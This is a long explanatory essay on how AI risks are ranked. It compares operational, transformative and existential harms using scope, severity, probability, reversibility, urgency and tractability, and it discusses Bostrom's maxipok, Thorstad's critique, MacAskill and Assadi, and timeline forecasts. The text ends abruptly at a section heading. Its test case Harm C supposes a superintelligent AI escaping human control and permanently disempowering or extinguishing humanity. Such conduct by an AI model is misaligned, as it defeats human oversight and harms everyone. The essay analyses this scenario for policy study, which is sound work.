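# How AI Risks Are Ranked: Existential Risk from Superintelligence Compared with Operational and Transformative Risks

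## Three kinds of AI risk and the measures used to rank them

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm, whether through a program's mistakes, somebody's misuse of it, its effect on a whole economy, or because people lose control of it. Researchers, companies and governments keep lists of such risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700, drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. Nobody can work on that many risks at once, so people also rank them. The sharpest disagreement concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some hold that the danger of such a system ending human history should rank first, while others would give priority to the harms that AI does now, or those it may soon do to work and politics.

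### Where the lines fall

An operational risk is a risk of harm from particular AI systems in use, through error, bias, insecurity, accident or misuse. A transformative risk is a risk of harm from AI changing the economy, politics or culture of a whole society, even where each system works as designed. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Three invented harms, one of each kind, serve as test cases for any scheme of ranking:

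- **Harm A (operational).** A faulty system wrongly stops the benefits of 20,000 people. The agency restores the payments within two years.
- **Harm B (transformative).** Over a decade AI takes most paid work, and income and power pass to a few firms and states.
- **Harm C (existential).** A superintelligent system escapes control, and humanity dies out or loses its power over its own future for good.

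This is a working division, as no single standard defines it, though some published schemes come close. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the literature into 13 categories, which range from operational concerns, through effects on democracy and fundamental rights, to irreversible changes to human society. But it counts control as an operational concern, whereas C begins with a failure of control. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, has a "systemic" category that fits B well. It covers harm that arises as AI becomes part of economic and political systems, so that civilisation drifts in a direction nobody intended even if each AI is aligned and its users are responsible. CeSIA acknowledges that some cases fall between its categories.

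"Operational" is the least settled of the labels. The AI researcher Ali Minai uses it for everything except AI's inherent dangers, which would put A and probably B under one heading. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, used it more narrowly in a 2018 taxonomy of military AI. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) reports that they meant risks linked to a system's intended functioning, and treated ethical and strategic risks as separate categories. The line between catastrophic and existential risk also varies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and treats existential risk as a subset of it. It is clearer to keep "catastrophic" for very large harms from which recovery is possible, because the chance of recovery is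 itself disputed.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) observes that writers usually separate existential risks from social ones by how far the harm spreads and how bad it is. This distinction already partly ranks the risks, because it defines existential risks as those with the widest and worst harms. It doesn't settle how likely those harms are, how soon they could come, or whether anyone can do much about them.

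### The measures

Scope is how many people a harm reaches, including people not yet born, and severity is how badly it hurts each of them. The two measures can rank harms in opposite orders. For example, a claimant in A who loses her home may suffer more than an office worker in B who loses a salary but receives a decent state income. Ordinary speech and some official documents don't distinguish between scope and severity.

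A probability of harm is hard to interpret unless the period is stated. A 1% chance every year compounds to about 40% over fifty years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), far more than a 1% chance over the whole century. The evidence for these probabilities also varies by harm. Auditors can count how often benefit systems have failed, but there are no past cases of C to count. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on a survey of AI researchers, warns that the respondents' figures for the worst outcomes are judgements about an unprecedented risk, not measured frequencies.

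Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a harm, including how fast and at what cost. The agency in A can make up every missed payment, but it cannot undo a tenant's eviction.

Urgency is how soon action must start to have an effect, which can be years before the harm occurs. If a safeguard takes eight years to build and the harm is ten years away, work must start within two years. Tractability is how much action can change the outcome. A harm that nobody can influence has zero tractability, however large it is.

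Chin collects other dimensions from earlier taxonomies, including geographic scale, recurrence and velocity, but most arguments about priority depend on the six above. The three harms compare roughly as follows.

| Measure | A: benefits stopped | B: work and power concentrated | C: control lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 20,000 people | Most workers and their dependants | Everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later |
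| Severity | Grave for some, for up to two years | Uneven; depends on who shares the new income | Death or permanent loss of power |
| Probability | Open to estimate from past failures | Disputed; economic trends give some guide | Disputed; no past cases |
| Reversibility | Mostly reversible | Harder every year, as the holders of power would have to give it up | Irreversible |
| Urgency | Before deployment, and again once errors appear | Before the concentration hardens | Before the system exists |
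| Tractability | High: testing, appeals, human review | Partial: taxes, competition law, public ownership | Contested; nobody can rehearse the real event |

Existential risk from superintelligence ranks highest on scope, severity and irreversibility, while operational risks rank highest on quality of evidence and tractability. Transformative risks don't rank highest on any measure, which may be part of the reason they get less attention in arguments between people focused on the other two.

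### Four ways to combine them

There are four common ways to turn the table's six rows into a ranking.

**Expected loss** is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For C, take 8 billion people alive and a probability of 1%:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths.

At a probability of one in a million, the same calculation gives 8,000 expected deaths. Both numbers are averages over possible outcomes, not forecasts of a death toll. The 80 million comes from a 99% chance that nobody dies of C and a 1% chance that everybody does. The calculation leaves out future generations and treats permanent disempowerment as if it were as bad as death.

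Comparing C with A requires a common measure for different kinds of harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that losing one's benefits for up to two years is a fiftieth as bad as dying. Then A, if it is certain to happen, is as bad as 20,000 ÷ 50 = 400 deaths. C at one in a million amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is still twenty times worse. A ranks above C only if the probability of C is below 400 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in 20 million. Defenders of ranking C first can point to how low that threshold is. Critics can reply that no evidence separates one in a million from one in a hundred million, so the calculation treats a guess as if it were a count. Both sides are right about the arithmetic but disagree about whether a number that nobody can check should guide policy at all.

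**A strict order** uses no exchange rate between categories. The top category always comes first, and lower categories only break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If existential risk has lexical priority, then cutting the probability of C by one in a trillion, which prevents 0.008 expected deaths among people now alive, comes ahead of preventing A for certain. Few people accept that when they see it written out. A strict order appeals to people because it protects something from being traded away in small pieces. It can also put present harms first. A government might hold that it must stop violating people's rights today before it spends anything on speculative dangers.

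**A threshold** separates harms that trigger special treatment from those that do not, based on size, probability or both. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, from the trade outlet IDM, reports a study that defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM adds that many risk-governance frameworks deem a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". C easily meets the size threshold, and B meets it on money and probably on damage to democracy. A does not, since its losses would total $400 million even if every claimant lost $20,000. Thresholds are easy to write into rules, but they discard information. They treat a $99 billion loss differently from a $101 billion one, yet count B and C as equals unless a further rule separates them.

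**A two-axis grid** plots one measure against another. Company risk registers use likelihood and impact, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses scope and severity. The grid can rank two harms when one is worse on both axes. But B may affect more people while A does more harm to each person it affects, and the grid can't rank them until somebody sets an exchange rate between scope and severity. The grid also leaves out any measure that has no axis, so a grid of scope against severity puts C in the worst corner whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion.

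### Where the next dollar goes

A ranking of harms differs from a list of spending priorities. Spending priorities depend on how much risk a given sum will remove, and the size of a risk is a poor guide to that.

Suppose $10 million could go toward reducing either A or C. Spending it on audits and an appeals process would cut the chance of A from 10% to 2%. At the exchange rate above, that prevents harm equivalent to 0.08 × 400 = 32 expected deaths. Spending it on C would do more good only if it lowered the probability of C by more than 32 ÷ 8,000,000,000, which is four in a billion. That threshold is very low for someone who thinks that a few good research results could substantially lower the danger. But someone who thinks that nobody yet knows what would help, or that the money might speed up the dangerous technology, can accept that C is by far the largest harm and still fund the audits.

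The best use of the next dollar also depends on how much has already been spent. The first audit of a benefits system catches the gross errors and the tenth catches little, so the best use can change from one harm to another even when the ranking of the harms does not. In the study that IDM describes, the five risks that experts rated most severe were not the same five that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe after cost-effective countermeasures. Inequality and unemployment, the core of harm B, appeared only in the second group.

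Published advice differs on which of these risks to prioritize. Chin cites one analysis in favor of making the study of catastrophe from superintelligence a significant research priority, and another in favor of prioritizing spending on the risks of "peripheral systems and savant software", meaning limited programs in or near use, over hypothetical superintelligence. The recommendations alone don't show whether their proponents disagree about how bad a catastrophe from superintelligence would be, how likely it is, or how much anyone can do about it.

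### Near and far, small and large

In 2026, forecasters disagree by decades about how far off superintelligence is. People often describe the dispute over ranking AI risks as near-term risk (A) against long-term risk (C), which assumes that superintelligence is a long way off.

At the early end, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away, according to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026). A panel of experts surveyed in April and May was at the late end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their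 AI Timelines* (2026) reports that their median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If most panelists do agree, the experts' median estimate of the year was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, estimated 2047.

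Different definitions do not explain the gap. The panel's definition requires a system to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is a lower standard, at least in skill, than beating the top experts, yet the panel expects it to be met about twenty years later.

The wording of a question still has a large effect on the answers. Portfolio reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between two milestones that sound nearly alike. It is also unclear which way the choice of respondents tilts such surveys. *Artificial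 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, while AI Impacts thinks its own sample has too few people from the leading AI companies. Hardly any survey asks about superintelligence itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news item, reports one that did, though its sample of 103 researchers is too small to settle anything. Of those researchers, 5.9% thought that superintelligence already exists and 12.7% that it could take more than 25 years.

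Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. In December 2025, the group's model had put superintelligence at July 2034, a date that 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, presented to Japanese readers as a retreat from an earlier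 scenario set in 2027. Forecasts that change this much within a year should have wide error bars in both directions.

Recent experience somewhat favours the earlier forecasts of superintelligence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. But 18 months of progress in capabilities is a limited test of anyone's ability to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

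A harm can be both large and near. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A harm can also be small and distant, like a benefits system that fails in 2045. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the capabilities that C requires could exist before the last claimant in A gets her money back, but if the expert panel's median is right, B could run its full decade before those capabilities exist.

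## Bostrom's grid: the argument for ranking existential risk first

Nick Bostrom's case for ranking existential risk first rests on how much humanity would lose, and depends very little on when superintelligence arrives. The case began with a grid in *Existential Risks* (2002), which described each risk by its scope, its intensity (Bostrom's word at the time for severity) and its probability. Scope and intensity form the grid's six cells. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways of living with it. A terminal harm kills its victims, or cripples them so badly that they lose most of their chance of the life they want.

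| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Existential risk is the only category in the bottom right-hand cell. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would fall in the "endurable" cell to its left because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

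Bostrom revised the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He added two levels of scope above global: trans-generational, for harms that last many generations, and pan-generational, for harms that reach all or almost all future generations. He also replaced intensity with severity, which has three levels (imperceptible, endurable and crushing). An existential risk is now one that is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. In the earlier grid, future people were an optional multiplier whose size depended on how far one discounts future benefits. They are now part of scope, so a short-lived global tyranny is in a different row from one that never ends.

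Bostrom says one could add probability as a third axis. Using the two-axis grid, he claims only that an existential risk is more serious than any other kind of risk with the same probability.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reprint the 2013 grid and adapt it into a scale of severity for AI risks. The lowest level covers individual and local harms, such as biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes. A risk becomes catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population over a wide area but allows recovery. The highest level covers existential risks, from which humanity never recovers its full potential.

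Grey and Segerie's ten per cent threshold, about 800 million people, counts people affected, not people killed, so it is less strict than it sounds beside thresholds of a million deaths. The 1918 influenza, one of their historical examples, killed 50–100 million people, perhaps 3–6% of everyone then alive, so it reaches the middle rung only if the sick are counted too. Mass unemployment could reach that rung without killing anyone. The top rung depends on permanence instead, so a catastrophe can grow very large without becoming existential.

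### Placing the three harms

Harm A, the stopped benefits, is local and endurable on both grids and belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder. If a claimant dies because she can't pay for heating, the harm to her is personal and terminal, but the grid shows this only if her case is listed separately.

Harm C, permanent loss of control to a superintelligence, is harder to classify than it looks, because Bostrom listed superintelligence under two headings in 2002. One was "bangs", or sudden extinction. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing that person. The other was "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a small part of what is possible and desirable, because a flawed superintelligence has imposed its goals.

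The difference matters because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. A superintelligence that killed every human and survived would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life. This would be an existential catastrophe in his sense only if we judge that the machines' future would be worth little, perhaps because they have no conscious experience. If the definition refers to human extinction, as it usually does, C qualifies without that judgement.

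Harm B, the concentration of work and power, starts out as global and endurable on Bostrom's grid and as catastrophic on the ladder. It can become existential in two ways that Bostrom describes. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology it could have had. A global regime might cause this by blocking further change and using surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible. In flawed realisation, humanity does reach that level of technology, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that the world achieves only a small part of the value it could have had and nobody can feasibly put this right later.

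B is existential only if it is both dismal and irremediable. If a few firms own all the AI permanently but pay everyone else a generous income, the outcome may be irremediable without being dismal. A brutal oligarchy that falls after eighty years is dismal but not irremediable. Neither outcome is existential, but during the first decade both might be hard to distinguish from a version of B that is. Placing B on the grid therefore requires forecasting how long the new order will last, which is at least as hard as making forecasts about superintelligence.

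### From the size of the future to a rule of action

Bostrom starts from an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but that the difference between the two wars is much larger. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, most people are right, because the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and killing everyone adds 80 million deaths. Parfit's view makes sense if the survivors' descendants also count, because only extinction prevents them from ever living.

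Bostrom then estimates how many descendants there could be. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, the future holds 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Extinction forfeits all of them. It also rules out recovery, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. It follows, on his assumptions, that even a minute reduction in the probability of extinction is worth a great deal. He takes one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

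10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

He regards 10¹⁶ as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them, he gets at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being right and calculates the value of reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. His printed result is equivalent to 10²⁰ lives, but multiplying his own inputs gives 10³⁰, so the printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting an error this large doesn't change his conclusion, which some readers may take as a sign that the argument is very robust and others as a reason to suspect it.

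He draws from this a rule called **maxipok**, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral ends. He distinguishes it from the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since some risk of extinction will always remain, under that rule we should assume extinction is coming and enjoy ourselves in the meantime.

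Under maxipok, operational harms matter mainly through their effect on existential risk. Bostrom suggests that even if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on that risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly outweigh the direct good. Repairing a benefits system would rank high only if it made humanity's survival more likely, for instance by helping governments learn to supervise AI.

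The argument ranks existential risks first as a class, but gives superintelligence no special place among them. In 2002 Bostrom listed scenarios of sudden extinction in rough order of probability. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He also thought it desirable to develop superintelligence early, because it could help with the other dangers. Ranking superintelligence above an engineered pandemic requires a probability for each, and some critics doubt that superintelligence is likely.

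### If the danger never ends

Bostrom counts a billion years of later life as a benefit of today's safety work. But people in every later century would also have to survive their own dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad works out what follows if each of those centuries is as dangerous as ours.

His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, has two quantities. One is v, the value of a century of human life, and the other is r, the chance that humanity goes extinct in any given century. Both stay constant for ever. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

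v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century the whole future is worth 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. If humanity survives this century, it has the value of the century itself plus the value of the future after it:

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

The probability of getting that far has risen by f × r, so the gain is

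f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether that risk was 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future that people save is shorter. Even removing this century's risk altogether is worth only v, the value of one century of human life.

With a billion people alive at a time, a century contains about a billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then gains 10⁻⁸ × v/r, which is 50 lives at r = 20%, compared with Bostrom's 100 million. For comparison, the $10 million audit of a benefits system in the earlier illustration prevented harm equivalent to 32 deaths. To get back to 10¹⁶ future lives, the risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. According to a summary of Thorstad's later paper on mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk, he thinks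 leading models inflate the value of reducing this risk by many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad then tries assumptions that make reducing risk more valuable. Later centuries may be better or more populous than ours, so he lets their value grow in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.5v at r = 20% and 50v at r = 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. He also considers an action that lowers the risk in every century. At r = 20%, a 10% cut for all time is worth five-ninths of v, and a 90% cut is worth 45v. In each version, the gain is largest for people who think the risk is low. Unless the danger comes to an end, believing that humanity is in great danger therefore weakens the case for ranking existential risk first, although it seemed to strengthen it.

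### If the danger passes

Ord and others reply that the high risk is temporary. They think that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period because its technology has advanced faster than its wisdom, and that once it learns to manage the technology, the risk will drop and stay low. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the time of perils.

Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, then 0.1% per century for ever. The chance of reaching safety is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A 10% cut in this century's risk lowers it to 18% and raises the chance of reaching safety to 0.82 × 0.8 = 65.6%. The safe future is worth 999v, so those 1.6 extra percentage points are worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v when the danger never ends. Thorstad gives the value of the same 10% cut for other cases:

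| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

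Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united, but Thorstad finds the mechanism vague. He points out that several nations already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting all nations would multiply the population that any one of them cares about by at most twenty, which is orders of magnitude less than the reply requires. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, whereas the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

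One argument Thorstad leaves aside, and the one that matters most for C, is that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Bostrom expects a technologically mature civilisation to have superintelligent advice on foreseeing disasters, as well as colonies in space that no single disaster could destroy. Anyone who believes that superintelligence is both the main danger and the means of ending it can accept all of Thorstad's algebra and still give C enormous weight. But that is true only if a controlled superintelligence would keep the risk down for thousands of centuries, and nobody has evidence about a period of that length.

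*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, raises a different objection, that nobody knows r. Suppose that 20% and 0.1% per century are equally credible. The future after this century is then worth either 5v or 1,000v, with an average of about 500v. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ is now worth about 5,000 lives, a hundred times as many as if r were known to be 20%. The critique adds that most existential risks, unlike superintelligence, would probably leave some people alive, so the rate at which humanity loses its future may be well below the total risk. Both points help the defender of C. But as the average takes in lower values of r, more of its value comes from unlikely possibilities.

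The model gives no reason to ignore C. If research could cut this century's risk by a tenth, the gain would be a tenth of a century of all human life, far more than the loss A could ever cause. Thorstad's result removes the astronomical multiplier, and therefore the basis for claiming that even the smallest reduction in existential risk outweighs any ordinary good.

### People who may never live

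Nearly all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives belong to people who don't exist yet and may never exist. He assumes that a life of a given length and quality is worth the same whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject this. They think that we should improve people's lives but have no duty to create happy people, so extinction would be terrible for the people it killed but no loss to people who were never born because of it.

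If only people now alive count, as in some cost-benefit models, Bostrom's reduction in risk saves 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 80 lives in expectation. C is still the worst of the three harms, but it no longer automatically outweighs the others.

Bostrom's ranking still holds if merely possible people count for somewhat less than actual people. If each possible future life counts for a thousandth of an actual one, the sum still comes to 100,000 lives. The future outweighs the present until the weight of each possible person falls below about one in a million. The ranking changes only if possible people count for practically nothing or the future is much shorter than Bostrom assumes. Discounting future lives at an annual rate has the same effect as shortening the future. At 1% a year, an endless future with a constant population is worth about a hundred years of the present.

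Bostrom argues that other moral views also support preventing extinction. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. He adds that we may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us, and that many people now alive want humanity to continue. Bostrom also notes that advanced technology could give existing people very long lives, so they may have more to lose than the few decades most of them expect.

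These are good reasons to care about extinction, but they don't include a number like 10¹⁶. A person could be loyal to the human project and still think that stopping a present injustice matters more than a tiny improvement in humanity's odds of survival. Bostrom grants that the priority of existential risk "may vary substantially among different moral theories". He cites James Lenman, who argues that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

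### No second try, and very small chances

Society usually learns about safety from accidents. After a benefits scandal like A, officials can find the error and change the rules. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this method is useless against existential risks because nobody would be left to apply the lesson, so people must foresee the danger and get their precautions right the first time. Grey and Segerie make the same argument about AI. They report that it leads some researchers to favour work on improbable disasters as well as current harms, though people disagree about the balance.

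The argument makes a convincing case that a safeguard against C must be in place before C happens. But it doesn't show that people can foresee the danger well enough to choose the right safeguard, and smaller failures may still give warnings. Bostrom accepts that minor asteroid impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a major one, but says that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. The misbehaviour of weaker AI systems may be a guide to C, depending on how closely a superintelligence would resemble them.

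Acting without evidence also has dangers. In 2002 Bostrom argued that a powerful state might have to attack a country that refused to regulate a technology capable of ending humanity. By 2013 he was warning that "speculative risk-mongering" could serve as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, and could even increase existential risk. He also wrote that the problem of minimising existential risk had no known solution. His calculation assumes that an action lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸. If the action is almost as likely to raise that probability by the same amount, the expected gain shrinks towards zero, however many lives are at stake.

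Even someone who is sure of the direction may object to basing the decision on such a small probability. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny chance of an enormous payoff overrides every ordinary consideration. The usual example is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected winnings are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a year's salary to play. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for his approach.

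Defenders can reply that the risk itself isn't small. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. In 2013 he described estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question, though he said they rely heavily on subjective judgement. These figures cover every existential risk, so the share from superintelligence is smaller. Even if the risk is large, any one grant may have only a tiny effect on it. The charge of fanaticism is strong against someone who claims that a small donation outweighs a million lives because it might shift the odds by a trillionth, but weak against a programme that would lower the risk by one percentage point and so prevent 80 million expected deaths among people already alive.

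Bostrom also has an answer to people who say the risk is negligible. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. The point is sound, but it applies to every disaster that people can describe but not rule out, so it does little to help rank C against the others.

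A more radical way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value, so that the future can be only so good. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a free and peaceful society of 100 billion very happy people. They think that, by common-sense intuition, no future could be good enough to justify trading this society for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of that better future. A limit on value explains the intuition, but it has odd consequences. If the limit applies to total value, the best choice today depends on how happy ancient societies were and whether happy aliens exist, because their happiness counts toward the limit. And if the universe already contains a great deal of value, our contribution is so small by comparison that someone who accepts the limit will make almost the same choices as someone who doesn't.

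### Suffering worse than extinction

The severity axis ends at "crushing", a level that includes both painless extinction and permanent misery. Bostrom notes that some theories of value recognise states much worse than death, and that one could extend the axis to a "hellish" level, but he doesn't pursue the idea. Others have made reducing severe future suffering their priority, and Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* lists it as one of several rival proposals for what matters most in the long run.

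Grey and Segerie classify suffering risks as a special kind of existential risk, one that could bring far more suffering than all of human history has contained. Their examples include trillions of sentient artificial minds working under terrible conditions, and simulated creatures that suffer in experiments. The case for ranking suffering risks above extinction is that a future full of torment has negative value, which is worse than the zero value of an empty future.

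This is a problem for maxipok, under which extinction and permanent torment are equal failures. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raised the chance of a hellish future by one would be an improvement under maxipok, yet almost anyone who compared the two outcomes would hesitate to adopt it. Bostrom accepts that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

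The opposite view has trouble with small probabilities too. MacAskill and Assadi consider someone who thinks that goodness has an upper limit but that suffering can get worse without end. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If the limit on goodness is low, they argue, humanity's survival would be bad on balance if there were more than a one in 10²² chance that somebody would devote all of those systems to producing suffering. They present this as a problem for limits on value and don't recommend extinction. Anyone who rejects Bostrom's calculation because it depends on a tiny probability has to reject this argument for the same reason. It is easier to defend the more moderate view that some futures with survivors are worse than extinction, and that people should work to prevent both.

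### Beyond survival

MacAskill and Assadi share Bostrom's concern for the very long term but reject maxipok. They ask the reader to suppose that small terrorist groups could build weapons able to kill everyone, and that a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But that government would be somewhat authoritarian and would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 1, the two choices compare as follows.

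- **Without the government:** 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
- **With the government:** 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

Under maxipok, people should form the government because doing so maximises the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. But forming it would leave the world worse off by 0.04, since the gain from greater safety is 0.01 and the loss from a worse future is 0.05.

Maxipok avoids this result only if such middling futures hardly ever occur. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the necessary assumption that possible futures cluster at either almost no value or very high value, with very little in between. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, grants that if Dichotomy were true, reducing existential risk would be the overwhelming priority. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide in this way. He has also suggested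 that many good-enough civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they would. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. They consider two other defences of Dichotomy. The first is that if value has a low upper limit, most surviving civilisations might come close to it, but this defence fails if badness has no matching limit. The second is that if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than ordinary uses, any future that misses it is nearly worthless by comparison. They are undecided about that claim. But different groups could control different parts of space, and if half of them used their share well, the total value would be somewhere in the middle.

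A defender of maxipok might say instead that only a catastrophe has permanent effects. Empires and ideologies fade, so on this view a slightly worse government this century makes no difference in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could change this, because digital systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups and enforce a constitution indefinitely. They think civilisation is at least as likely to enter such a permanent state this century as to go extinct. Much of their case against maxipok depends on this judgement, which is about technology that nobody has built.

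If they are right, B rises the most in the ranking. A permanent concentration of power that made the future only 5% worse would not be existential, because the loss is too small to count as drastic, so it would get no weight under maxipok. But a 60% chance of that outcome lowers the future's expected value by 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%, while a 2% chance of losing everything through C lowers it by 2%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that B can outrank C even for someone who accepts Bostrom's view of future generations.

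MacAskill and Assadi would replace the single goal of avoiding existential catastrophe with a list of "grand challenges", which are events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. If B carried a 10% chance of the same permanent 5% loss, it would reduce the future's expected value by 0.5%. It would join the list if decisions made now could prevent a fifth of that reduction, which is one part in a thousand.

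## Cost-benefit models that leave out future generations

When government economists judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they mostly count deaths among people alive now or soon, and put a price on preventing them. They rarely count people who might live in a million years. This removes the enormous weight that future generations would otherwise add to existential risk. It also makes existential risk less distinct as a category, because extinction then counts as only slightly worse than a disaster that leaves a few survivors. Economists using this method would assess the escape of a superintelligence on the same terms as nuclear war and pandemics.

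### The price of a small risk

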